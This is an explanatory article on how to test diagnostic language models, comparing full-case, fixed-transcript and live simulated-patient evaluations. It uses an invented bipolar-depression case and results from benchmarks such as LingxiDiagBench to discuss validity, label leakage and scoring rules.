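# Testing diagnostic language models with fixed transcripts or live simulated consultations

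## Two ways to test a diagnostic language model

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of human writing, that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Mehandru, Miao and colleagues reported in *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* (2024) that patients were already using them to make sense of their clinical notes, and that some medical centres were exploring whether a model could help with triage, the first sorting of patients by need.

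A language model that diagnoses patients needs testing before anyone relies on it. Researchers have two main ways to do this. They can give the model a finished consultation to read and ask for the diagnosis, or they can have it conduct the consultation, with a second language model playing the patient, and ask for the diagnosis at the end. The model chooses the questions only in the second test, and those questions determine much of the information it has to reason about.

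### What happens in a consultation

A patient arrives with a complaint, usually described briefly. The clinician takes a history: when the problem began, what makes it worse, what illnesses run in the family, and what medicines the patient takes. The clinician then examines the patient and orders tests. Each finding makes some diagnoses more likely and others less so, which guides the clinician's next question. Eventually the clinician has to decide that the evidence is enough and commit to a diagnosis.

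A *doctor agent* is a language model that takes the clinician's role in a test. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) limits the doctor agent to three actions: asking the patient a question in its own words, requesting a particular examination or test, or stating a final diagnosis, which ends the encounter. The agent starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming, and has to ask for everything else. If it has not given a diagnosis after 50 turns, it must give one based on the information it has.

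The *simulated patient* is a second language model that answers the doctor agent's questions from a written description of the case, which the doctor agent does not have. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a dialogue-based benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), gives the simulated patient the complete case record. Ravenda and colleagues give it only what a patient could plausibly report. A separate agent holds the examination and test results and returns only those that the real treating team obtained.

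The *reference diagnosis* is the answer that counts as correct. Ravenda and colleagues took their cases from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so their reference is the treating team's final diagnosis, often supported by a tissue sample. The *grader* decides whether the doctor agent's answer matches the reference diagnosis. It can be a person, a program that compares diagnostic codes, or another language model. Ravenda and colleagues use a language model that grades each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

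### Three formats under two names

The literature mostly sorts these tests into "static" and "interactive" (or "dynamic"). For example, *ClinVerse* (2026), which describes a simulated diagnostic environment, separates tests that use fixed evidence from consultations with simulated patients. But "fixed evidence" covers two quite different things.

In a *full-case test*, the model gets the whole case except the diagnosis at once, including the history, examination and test results. Someone has already collected the findings and often picked out the ones that matter. In a *fixed-transcript test*, every model reads the same finished conversation between a clinician and a patient, real or simulated, and gives a diagnosis based only on what came up in that conversation. In a *live test*, the doctor agent questions a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis from its own interview.

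The notation of Ravenda and colleagues makes the difference exact. They write a case as $(x_0, S, R, d^*)$, where $x_0$ is the opening sentence, $S$ the simulated patient's script, $R$ the list of examination and test results, and $d^*$ the reference diagnosis. Let $\pi$ stand for the model and $\hat{d}$ for its answer. A full-case test is then

$$\hat{d} = \pi(x_0, S, R)$$

and a live test is

$$\hat{d} = \pi(h), \qquad h = (x_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t),$$

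where each $a$ is something the model asked or requested and each $o$ is the reply. A fixed-transcript test fits the second formula with one change: somebody else chose the $a$'s.

That change affects what we can conclude from comparing scores. $S$ and $R$ together contain everything the doctor agent could find out, so Ravenda and colleagues treat a model's full-case score as a ceiling on its live score. A transcript score is not a ceiling, because the doctor agent may interview better or worse than the recorded clinician did, and that difference alone can make the live score higher or lower than the transcript score.

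Papers use "static" to describe different kinds of test, so readers who see a "static accuracy" have to check what the model read. Many published comparisons of "static" with "interactive" testing use full cases for the static side. Ravenda and colleagues do this, as does *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, which uses board-examination vignettes, short written cases with all the data upfront. *AutoMedic* (2025), a framework for testing medical chatbots, compares accuracy in conversation with accuracy in "static QA", which is plain question answering without a transcript. *LingxiDiagBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese psychiatric consultations with both a fixed-transcript and a live format, uses "static" for the transcripts. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (Na, Hua and colleagues, 2025) applies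 "static diagnosis" to any fixed set of data, including complete dialogues and social media posts.

The word "multi-turn" can also mislead. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) splits an examination question into pieces (age and sex, main complaint, laboratory results and so on) and rewords each as a chat message. The result looks like a consultation, but the model receives a full case in instalments and cannot influence what comes next.

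### An invented case

Psychiatry shows the difference between the formats well, because so much of the evidence there comes from the interview.

People with unipolar depression have only depressive periods, while in bipolar disorder these alternate with mania or its milder form, hypomania, which involve elated or irritable mood, high energy and little need for sleep. The two illnesses can look identical while the patient is depressed, as psychiatrists said in the interviews for *Opportunities for digital health technology*. The patient's history distinguishes them, but patients tend to leave out past mania or hypomania. Earlier hypomania can go unnoticed unless the clinician specifically explores it, according to *Detecting bipolarity using the Lebanese Arabic hypomania checklist (HCL-32)*, since people may not think to report a time when they felt good and got a lot done. The distinction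 matters because doctors usually treat unipolar depression with antidepressants and bipolar disorder with long-term mood stabilisers, and antidepressants can set off mania in a patient with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, as Niktabe and Massoubre explain in *Distinguishing bipolar disorder from unipolar depression in general practice* (2026).

An invented patient, a 34-year-old teacher, has felt low for two months, sleeps badly and has lost interest in her work. She has had two similar spells before, the first at 19. Four years ago she also had ten days when she slept three hours a night, felt brilliant, talked fast and began writing two books at once. Her colleagues noticed, but she went on teaching and saw no doctor. The reference diagnosis is bipolar disorder. In her recorded consultation, the clinician asked about mood, sleep, appetite, work, suicidal thoughts and earlier low spells, but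 not about periods of elated mood, and she did not bring them up.

| Format | What the model reads | Are the ten elated days in it? | What the grader scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | The whole description above, without the diagnosis | Yes | A diagnosis from complete evidence |
| Fixed transcript | The recorded consultation | No | A diagnosis from the recorded clinician's evidence |
| Live test | The doctor agent's own interview | Only if a question brings them out | A diagnosis from whatever the doctor agent found out |

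If a model reads the full case and answers "depression", it has made a mistake of knowledge or reasoning, because the case mentioned the ten days.

On the transcript, the same answer is sensible, but the grader marks it wrong. The teacher had an early first episode and repeated episodes, which Niktabe and Massoubre list among the features that point towards bipolar disorder. But they also conclude that no such feature predicts the illness well enough by itself. The best reply would be "depression, but ask about past elated moods". A test that accepts only a single diagnosis can't credit that reply, but it gives the point to a model that guesses "bipolar disorder".

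The source of the reference diagnosis also matters here. If it came from the recorded clinician, who had no reason to suspect anything but depression, every model that answers "depression" is scored as correct, even though it and the clinician have both misdiagnosed the patient.

In the live test, a doctor agent might ask whether she has ever felt unusually well and hardly needed sleep. She would then tell it about the ten days, and it could work out the diagnosis. A doctor agent that asks only the recorded clinician's questions learns no more than the transcript readers did. The grader sees only the final diagnosis, so the grade doesn't show whether a wrong diagnosis came from a question the agent never asked or from a useful reply it failed to weigh.

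All this assumes that the simulated patient doesn't reveal too much. If it gives its full history in reply to "How have you been?", the doctor agent gets credit for questions it did not ask. Ravenda and colleagues warn that such a patient would turn the live test back into a full-case test, and they instruct theirs to answer only the question asked, briefly and in lay language. An instruction like this is a *disclosure rule*, which sets what the simulated patient volunteers, what it says only when asked and what it withholds.

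The case description can also be at fault, because a live test based on a transcript can inherit the transcript's gaps and make them worse. In *DocCHA* (2025), which presents an interactive diagnosis system, the simulated patient answers from a real consultation transcript and replies "I didn't notice that" to anything the transcript does not cover. Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, require a plain denial in the same situation. Under that rule, if the source were the teacher's transcript, a doctor agent that asked the right question would be told "no" and would then have more reason to settle on depression than an agent that never asked.

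### Where the formats come from

The full-case format grew out of examinations for medical students. Researchers have tested medical language models mainly on multiple-choice sets such as MedQA (*VeriSim*, 2026). MedQA's questions follow the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical diagnostic question describes a patient in a paragraph, with the history already taken, and offers a few answers.

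Some fixed transcripts record interviews with real people. In one study covered in the survey by Na and colleagues, researchers had GPT-4 and Llama 2 extract information from 411 interviews to assess post-traumatic stress disorder. Other transcripts are synthetic. Xu and colleagues started from recorded outpatient consultations at the Shanghai Mental Health Center, but two language models, one playing the psychiatrist and one the patient, generated the 16,000 dialogues in their main dataset from artificial case records that imitate the real ones.

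The live format is modelled on the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a practical examination in which medical students move through a series of timed stations. Gleeson (2026), who helped devise it, recounts its history in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*. Clinical examinations in the early 1970s consisted of one long case and several short ones, and critics complained that examiners marked them inconsistently. Gleeson wanted to remove what he calls the "luck of the draw". As a student he had sat a histology test in which everyone moved along a row of microscopes and looked at the same slides. Ronald Harden and colleagues had published a preliminary report on a structured clinical examination in 1975, and the two ideas came together in Dundee. The first OSCE took place there in the surgery finals of June 1977, with 20 stations and examiners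 who marked from checklists. The name first appeared in print in 1979.

A station with a patient in it works only if the patient behaves the same way for every student. The patient is therefore played by a *standardised patient*, a person trained to portray a patient realistically and repeatably. According to Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, standardised patients are trained to be strictly repeatable in high-stakes examinations, so that each candidate gets an equal chance, but in teaching they can respond more freely and authentically to each student.

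Mehandru and colleagues proposed adapting the OSCE for language models as an "AI-SCE" (artificial intelligence structured clinical examination). They cited AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversation, whose developers had already compared it with primary care physicians in an OSCE-style test. But using people as patients is expensive. In *LLM-Mini-CEX*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted a scale for rating doctors' real consultations and found that using it by hand would require annotators to play the patients and ten experts to judge each dialogue. They instead trained a language model on 120,000 medical dialogues to play the patient, and used ChatGPT for the grading. Both kinds of patient remain in use. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists patient actors alongside language models that work from a written case.

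A fixed transcript gives every model the same evidence, and anyone can rerun the test, but it doesn't test which questions a model would ask. A live test does, though its score depends partly on how well another language model plays the patient.

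## Deciding what the score should measure

Before choosing a format, a test builder has to decide which ability the score should measure. "Good at diagnosis" covers several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61.2% defined what they measured as a composite of smaller abilities. They recommend measuring each component separately.

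### Five parts of diagnostic skill

Teachers of medicine already divide the skill this way. In *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, Thampy, Willert and Ramani (2019) match each step of a standard teaching model with ways to assess a student. An examiner has to watch the student with a patient to judge how the student gathers information, but can judge the diagnosis by listening to the student present the case. They also report that students' marks for a consultation, the written note after it and the oral presentation correlate poorly, probably because each draws on different elements of reasoning.

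*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) lists three skills for language models: picking the most informative next question or test, weighing its likely yield against its cost and burden, and recognising when there is enough evidence. It helps to treat choosing questions and choosing tests as separate skills, and to add interpretation and communication to the list.

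Only a live test can directly score how well a model chooses questions. With a fixed transcript, a test builder can at most hide the clinician's next question and check whether the model proposes the same one, which rewards agreement with the clinician.

*Choosing tests* raises the same difficulty. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used real records to evaluate a model's choice of a single next step. To evaluate a whole diagnostic workup, they needed a second model to generate a result for any examination the diagnostic model requested, because a record holds results only for the examinations that took place. Accuracy also doesn't reflect what the tests cost. In Nori and colleagues' live evaluation, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850 per case, while the older GPT-4o diagnosed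 49.3% correctly at $2,745.

Knowing when to stop is easier to score without a simulated patient. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 MedQA examination questions, and five models still picked a wrong option 55–81% of the time. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 case reports one finding at a time and let the model answer or wait at each turn. They marked the first turn at which the evidence ruled out all nine alternative diagnoses, and counted an answer before that turn as premature and waiting after it as delayed. The small model Qwen3-8B answered prematurely in 99.1% of cases. When the researchers held back premature answers until the marked turn, accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points.

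*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* supports the view that knowing when to stop is a separate skill. When the diagnostic question came before the evidence, models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns, although they were told to wait until they had enough evidence. When the question came last, accuracy returned to within about four points of the full-case level on average. But in both of these tests, waiting carries no penalty, and the next finding arrives whatever the model does. In an interview, a doctor agent has to work out what information it still needs and ask for it.

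Full cases are the best test of *interpreting the evidence*. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider them well suited to "summary interpretation given complete information". Transcripts also test interpretation, but on the less complete evidence that a clinician actually collected. The score from a live consultation depends on how well the model both gathers and interprets evidence. In any format, a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of sound interpretation because the model may have guessed. Zhan and colleagues therefore separately score whether the model can support its diagnosis with the key positive and negative findings.

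To measure how well a model *communicates* with a patient, a test needs a patient who can reply. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a live test built on health records, scores communication separately from information gathering, reasoning and treatment safety. A grader can also judge the wording of a written answer to a full case or transcript. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) include a scale for this in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, which they have not yet validated. They caution that a score applies to one response under stated conditions and is not direct evidence of general clinical competence.

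| Part of the skill | Full case | Fixed transcript | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | No | Only agreement with the recorded clinician | Yes |
| Choosing tests | No | Only agreement with the tests on record | Yes, if the simulation can supply results |
| Knowing when to stop | Only whether the model declines when no option fits | Yes, if the builder reveals the transcript in pieces | Yes, mixed with the choice of questions |
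| Interpreting the evidence | Yes, on complete evidence | Yes, on the clinician's evidence | Only together with gathering |
| Communicating | Written explanation only | Written explanation only | Yes, with a simulated listener |

### What each test estimates

The earlier notation used $\pi$ for the whole model. Splitting the model in two makes the difference between the formats exact. A *questioning policy* $\pi$ takes the conversation so far and gives a probability for each possible next step: a question, a test request or the decision to stop. A *diagnostic rule* $f$ takes the finished history $h$ and returns a diagnosis. Let $\pi_\alpha$ be the doctor agent's policy and $\pi_\beta$ the recorded clinician's. Let $P$ describe how real patients reply and $\hat{P}$ how the simulated patient replies. The accuracy of any combination is

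$$V(\pi, f, P) = \Pr\left[f(h) = d^*\right], \qquad h \text{ produced by } \pi \text{ questioning } P,$$

where the probability runs over cases and over the ways each interview could go.

Someone who wants a model to interview patients needs to know $V(\pi_\alpha, f, P)$, the accuracy of the agent's own questions and its own reasoning with real patients. Neither test gives this number:

$$\text{fixed transcripts of real visits: } V(\pi_\beta, f, P) \qquad\qquad \text{live test: } V(\pi_\alpha, f, \hat{P})$$

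Transcripts of real consultations record real patients' answers, but the questions didn't come from the model being tested. In a live test, the model generates the questions and a simulated patient answers them. Synthetic transcripts, like those of Xu and colleagues, have simulated patients and questions that didn't come from the tested model.

### Why reweighting cannot recover an unasked question

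*Off-policy evaluation* is a standard method for estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. If it worked on transcripts, it would score the agent's questioning on real patients' replies, with no simulation. In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) determined when the method works for a closely related problem. They considered a program that decides which medical tests to order, evaluated on records in which doctors made those decisions.

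The simplest version gives each recorded history a weight,

$$w(h) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_\alpha(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid h_{t-1})},$$

where $a_t$ is the step the clinician took at turn $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation before it. The estimate is the average of $w(h)$ over all transcripts, counting only those that $f$ diagnoses correctly. Interviews that the agent would have conducted more often than the clinician did count for more. The patient's replies drop out of the formula because the same patient would have answered either interviewer.

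The method needs *overlap*, which means that in any situation, the clinician must have had some chance of taking each step the agent might take. As von Kleist and colleagues point out, this can fail when the agent's decisions differ significantly from the clinicians'. The method also assumes that the record contains everything that guided the clinician's choices. That assumption fails if a psychiatrist asks about mania because the patient is talking unusually fast, since a written transcript doesn't show speed.

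The teacher with low mood shows what happens without overlap. Suppose a hospital has 100 recorded consultations with patients like her, and in none of them did the clinician ask about past elated mood. Later follow-up established that 80 of the patients have depression and 20 have bipolar disorder. The doctor agent under test always asks about elated mood right after asking about sleep. The recorded clinicians all did something else at that turn, and the agent has zero probability of doing the same. One zero makes the whole product zero, so all 100 transcripts get a weight of zero and the estimate contains no information about the agent. If the agent asks only half the time and otherwise chooses as the clinicians did, each transcript gets a weight of ½. The weights should average 1, but they fall short because no transcript represents the interviews in which the agent asks.

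More transcripts from the same clinicians would not help. Two versions of the hospital could produce identical transcripts if nobody asked the 20 bipolar patients about elated periods. In the first, all 20 would describe such periods if asked, and in the second, all 20 would deny ever having had one. An agent that asks, and diagnoses bipolar disorder only when a patient reports an elated period, would diagnose all 100 patients correctly in the first hospital but only 80 in the second. We cannot tell from the transcripts which hospital we are in.

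*Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (Zhang, 2026) proves a result of this kind for measurements taken over time. In one example, two processes produce exactly the same data when a study measures each subject at one fixed moment. Measurements at two other moments could explain 68% of the variation in the outcome under one process and 83% under the other. Even infinite data from the single fixed moment would not show which process was at work. Zhang also shows that targeted extra measurements can resolve the ambiguity. For the hospital, that would mean having clinicians ask about elated mood in some of the consultations they record.

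With only a few such recordings, the estimate is possible but imprecise. If one clinician in 100 asks the question at that turn, those transcripts get a weight of 100 and the result depends on a few patients. The ratios also multiply over the interview. If the agent always takes a step that clinicians took half the time at each turn, a matching transcript has a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ after ten turns.

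Von Kleist and colleagues offer a method that needs less overlap. If asking for a fact doesn't change it, the agent can request recorded facts in any order, with a correction for requests that the record can't answer. That assumption is reasonable for a blood test but less so for an interview, where one question can help the patient remember the answer to the next. Even when the assumption holds, the agent can't obtain facts that nobody collected.

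The other solution is to model the missing replies. Von Kleist and colleagues include an estimator that learns from the records how results tend to depend on what came before, then simulates the new policy. A live test does much the same, but uses a language model and a case description instead of patterns learned from records. In Nori and colleagues' pilot studies, doctors and models often requested details that the published cases did not contain. The reply "Not Available" revealed which lines of inquiry the original doctors had ignored, so the researchers had a language model invent findings consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic. Ravenda and colleagues avoid invented test results by returning only the original team's, but their agent can't benefit from a sensible test that the team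 didn't order.

A live test therefore avoids the overlap problem by assuming that the simulated patient answers as a real patient would. It can score the question about elated mood only if the teacher's case description includes the ten elated days and the simulated patient reports them realistically.

### A repeatable score of the wrong ability

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl on psychological tests. The 2025 paper's examples include the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on the severity of depression. A 1982 check found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well, two only partly, and agitation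 not at all. Even perfectly consistent answers would not measure agitation. Fixed transcripts similarly leave out the model's choice of questions.

*Ecological validity* is how far a result carries over to the real setting the test represents. *Reproducibility* means that repeating the test gives the same result. Fixed transcripts are highly reproducible, which can make them look more rigorous than they are. A benchmark can return the same score each time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure, which is why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient".

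A transcript score can be perfectly repeatable and still fail to distinguish a poor interviewer from an excellent one. Suppose agent A never asks patients about elated mood and agent B always does. When both diagnose from transcripts of the 100 consultations, they read the same evidence, and if nothing else in it separates the two illnesses, both sensibly answer "depression" every time. Both score 80%, and with the randomness in their output switched off, they will score 80% on every rerun. If each interviewed the patients itself, and the patients answered frankly, A would still score 80% but B would score 100%.

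Medical educators have misjudged what a test measures before. Thampy and colleagues recount that in the 1970s examiners liked "patient management problems", written cases in which candidates chose what to do next. The cases were meant to assess problem-solving, but later work suggested that they mostly tested knowledge, and experienced clinicians did not always outscore juniors. Their use has since declined.

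Live tests cover more of the ability, but they aren't necessarily valid. Thampy and colleagues arrange assessments on a four-level pyramid devised by the educator George Miller: *knows*, *knows how*, *shows how* and *does*. Written cases belong to the lower two levels and the OSCE to the third. Only observation at work assesses the top level. Thampy and colleagues warn that skill in a simulation does not automatically transfer to work. Testing a doctor agent with a simulated patient assesses *shows how* at best. Alaa and colleagues want benchmark builders to test whether a model's benchmark score predicts its accuracy on similar real cases from hospital records. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity and only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

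### When the transcript is the realistic test

All of this counts against fixed transcripts only if the model will ask the questions. Some products never ask any. Software that listens to a visit, writes the note and suggests a diagnosis works from whatever the doctor and patient say. So does a program that searches old notes for missed diagnoses.

When these products are in use, the recorded clinician's policy $\pi_\beta$ will produce the evidence, so $V(\pi_\beta, f, P)$ is the number a buyer needs. In the hospital where nobody asks about elated mood, a model that reads the recordings will be correct for 80% of the patients. A live test would replace the clinicians with an interviewer that isn't part of the product and the patients with a simulation, and it could easily give a higher score than the model would achieve at that hospital.

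The argument holds only if the transcripts come from real visits with clinicians who work much like those who will use the product. If the product will receive automatic speech recognition output with its errors, the test should use that too. The argument also fails if the software prompts the doctor during the visit. A prompt such as "ask about past elated moods" changes what the doctor asks, and recordings made without the prompt can't show how the patient would have answered.

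### Matching the claim to the test

Alaa and colleagues propose that every medical benchmark should come with explicit claims for hospitals to check. The claim also largely determines which test format to use. Ravenda and colleagues, for example, say that accuracy on complete cases should not count as evidence that a model can conduct an encounter. They consider this especially important where the model talks to the patient before a clinician does, because its questions then determine what evidence will be available.

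| Claim about the model | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| "Diagnoses from a complete record" | Full cases, with the diagnosis and any discussion of it removed |
| "Summarises and diagnoses from a recorded visit" | Fixed transcripts of real visits, with a reference diagnosis that doesn't depend on the recorded clinician alone, and a separate grade for the summary |
| "Notices when a visit has left the diagnosis open" | Fixed transcripts that include some with too little evidence, and a grader that credits "not enough information" |
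| "Suggests questions to the doctor during the visit" | Live consultations in which a clinician uses the tool, compared with consultations without it |
| "Chooses sensible tests" | A live test that can return results for tests outside the original record and that counts their cost |
| "Can interview patients before the doctor does" | A live test with a simulated patient whose behaviour someone has checked, followed by interviews with people |
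| "Explains a diagnosis so that patients understand it" | Live conversations with people, who then report what they understood |
| "Improves diagnosis in this clinic" | A study with the clinic's own patients |

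## Building a test from fixed transcripts

Building a fixed-transcript test means collecting consultations, attaching a reference diagnosis to each, making sure the text doesn't give the diagnosis away, choosing a scoring rule, and keeping some cases hidden from the people who train models. LingxiDiagBench, a Chinese psychiatric benchmark by Xu and colleagues, is a useful example because it reports results on both real and generated transcripts.

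### Obtaining the transcripts

Clinic recordings are the most realistic source, but they take a lot of work. Xu and colleagues collected recordings from about 4,500 outpatients at the Shanghai Mental Health Center, ran speech recognition on them and checked the transcripts by hand. They kept the 1,709 cases with both a verified transcript and a well-annotated medical record. Hand-checking matters because a missing "not" can turn a denied symptom into a reported one. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) transcribed a set of English interviews automatically in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, with a word error rate of 15.3%. Whole turns can also go missing. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) lists missing interviewer utterances among the faults of DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of 189 depression-screening interviews. Comparing a sample of transcripts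 with the audio will reveal both problems.

Published case reports are easier to get. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, turned 24 reports from internal medicine into dialogues. A language model extracted the facts and left a field empty if the report did not contain that information. Every tested model received the history first, then the examination and routine laboratory results, then the images one by one, and finally the most revealing test results. This measures how well a model interprets evidence as it builds up. But a case report is a specialist's edited account, so a dialogue based on it contains few of the irrelevant or confused answers that a real patient gives.

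Two language models can produce as many transcripts as the builder wants. Xu and colleagues created artificial patient records by sampling characteristics from the real cases, and used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to play the psychiatrist. The 16,000 resulting cases match the clinic's mix of diagnoses to within half a percentage point, though 7.7% of the patients are under 18, compared with 0.8% at the clinic.

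Matching the statistics of the records doesn't make the conversations realistic. The simulated patient's instructions begin with the diagnosis. Real patients often don't know theirs, and a model given the diagnosis may describe the illness the way a textbook would. Generated patients with the same diagnosis could then sound more alike than real patients do.

### Setting the reference diagnosis

A label can be wrong, or correct but impossible to infer from the transcript.

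Wrong labels often come from using a convenient substitute for a diagnosis. DAIC-WOZ labels people as depressed or not by their score on a short self-report questionnaire, which is a screening result rather than a diagnosis. Watawana and colleagues also found people in an extended version of the dataset whose label contradicted their questionnaire score, an error that a simple check of labels against scores catches.

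Clinicians can disagree about a diagnosis, which a single answer key does not show. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28. Kappa is 0 when two clinicians agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the labels in a test are this unreliable, a model can lose points for disagreeing with one psychiatrist when another would have agreed with it. If two clinicians label the cases independently, the test's builders can measure how unreliable the labels are.

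In generated transcripts, by contrast, the label is certain because the diagnosis is in the artificial record before the dialogue is written, but the interviewer may never uncover the evidence for it, as with the invented teacher's ten elated days. In LingxiDiagBench, the model playing the psychiatrist follows a five-phase outline that covers topics such as symptoms, their causes and suicide risk, but doesn't list past elated mood as a topic. A test builder can find such cases by asking psychiatrists to diagnose a sample of the simulated patients using only the transcripts, and letting them answer "not enough information".

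### Removing the diagnosis from the text

Doctors often name the illness at the end of a visit, so anyone building a test from the transcript has to cut or edit that part. A drug name or a reference to an earlier hospital letter can reveal the diagnosis just as clearly. Wang and colleagues found that figure captions, later sections and confirmatory test results can leak the answer in case reports, so they removed captions and held back the most decisive results until the last turn.

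The doctor's questions can also reveal the diagnosis. In the DAIC-WOZ dataset, an animated interviewer called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, chooses from 191 set phrases. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one classifier on the participants' answers alone and another on Ellie's side alone. They measured each with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The classifier trained on Ellie's side scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the one trained on the answers. When participants said they had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asked follow-up questions such as whether they still went to therapy, and the classifier had learned to detect those questions. The researchers reached 0.90, then the highest published score from text alone on that dataset, by labelling someone depressed only when both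 classifiers agreed.

Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more datasets. On Italian interviews in which the interviewer said very little, one type of classifier scored 0.98 from the interviewer's turns and 0.79 from the participants'. On the held-out DAIC-WOZ test interviews, however, the same type of classifier did better with the participants' turns, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.53 from the interviewer's.

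The doctor's questions in a transcript can reveal what the doctor suspects. This is acceptable when testing software that reads real visits, since it will have those questions in practice. But a high score then partly reflects the doctor's suspicions, and doesn't show that the model can interpret a patient's answers by itself. A test builder can measure the effect by running the test once with only the doctor's turns. If accuracy barely falls, the questions reveal much of the answer.

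### Choosing the scoring rule

LingxiDiagBench tests diagnosis at three levels of difficulty, with 1,000 test cases in the synthetic set. The two-way task is to tell depression from anxiety in patients who have only one of them. The four-way task adds "mixed" and "other". The twelve-way task uses categories from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and allows up to two codes per patient.

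The categories need checking. The instructions for the four-way task define "mixed" as patients who meet the criteria for both depression and anxiety, but also as patients who reach the threshold for neither. A severely ill patient and a mildly ill one can therefore have the same correct answer.

Small differences in the scoring rule can change a score greatly. On the synthetic twelve-way task, Qwen3-8B has an accuracy of 1.2%, but its first-listed diagnosis is correct 45.9% of the time. The most likely reason for the gap is that accuracy requires the whole list of codes to match, and the model usually adds extra ones. GPT-5-Mini scores 40.9% and 48.7% on the same two measures, so comparing the models by accuracy alone would make Qwen3-8B look almost unable to diagnose.

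Software faults can look like poor diagnosis too. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 25.4% on the four-way task with the clinic transcripts, with an average F1 of 0.102 across the four categories. A program that gave every patient the same answer would get nearly the same scores. Since the model scored 40.2% on the synthetic transcripts, the scoring program may have failed to read the model's answers on the clinic transcripts. Counting unreadable answers separately would show whether this happened.

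Giving the model a list of possible diagnoses also makes the test easier. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on public medical examination questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer choices to 50.9% without them. In the teacher's case, a list that includes bipolar disorder supplies a diagnosis the model might not generate from the patient's story alone.

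Free-text answers avoid that hint but need more careful grading. Wang and colleagues consider exact matching too brittle because correct answers can differ in wording and detail. They have a language model compare meanings instead, and require details such as the cause or site of a disease when omitting them would change the diagnosis.

### Checking the test with a word counter

Xu and colleagues ran their test on simple classifiers as well as on language models. These classifiers use *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns a transcript into a list of word weights:

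$$\text{weight of word } w \text{ in transcript } d = (\text{count of } w \text{ in } d) \times \ln\frac{N}{N_w},$$

where $N$ is the number of transcripts and $N_w$ the number that contain the word. Suppose that 700 of 14,000 transcripts contain "palpitations" and 12,600 contain "sleep". Two mentions of palpitations then have a weight of about 6.0, and two mentions of sleep only 0.2. A standard statistical method, such as logistic regression, learns from labelled examples which weights go with which diagnosis. In its basic form, with single words, the method ignores word order and can't tell "I get palpitations" from "I never get palpitations".

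On the synthetic transcripts, this word counter had the best overall score of any method.

| Transcripts | Method | Two-way accuracy | Four-way accuracy | Twelve-way, first diagnosis correct | Twelve-way, average F1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Word counts with logistic regression | 0.753 | 0.476 | 0.496 | 0.295 | 0.533 |
| Synthetic | Grok-4.1-Fast, the best language model | 0.841 | 0.470 | 0.465 | 0.195 | 0.521 |
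| Synthetic | Qwen3-32B | 0.827 | 0.438 | 0.470 | 0.188 | 0.506 |
| Clinic | Word counts with logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.442 | 0.275 | 0.491 |
| Clinic | Word counts with a support vector machine | 0.787 | 0.424 | 0.413 | 0.266 | 0.494 |
| Clinic | Qwen3-32B, the best language model | 0.824 | 0.524 | 0.472 | 0.278 | 0.548 |

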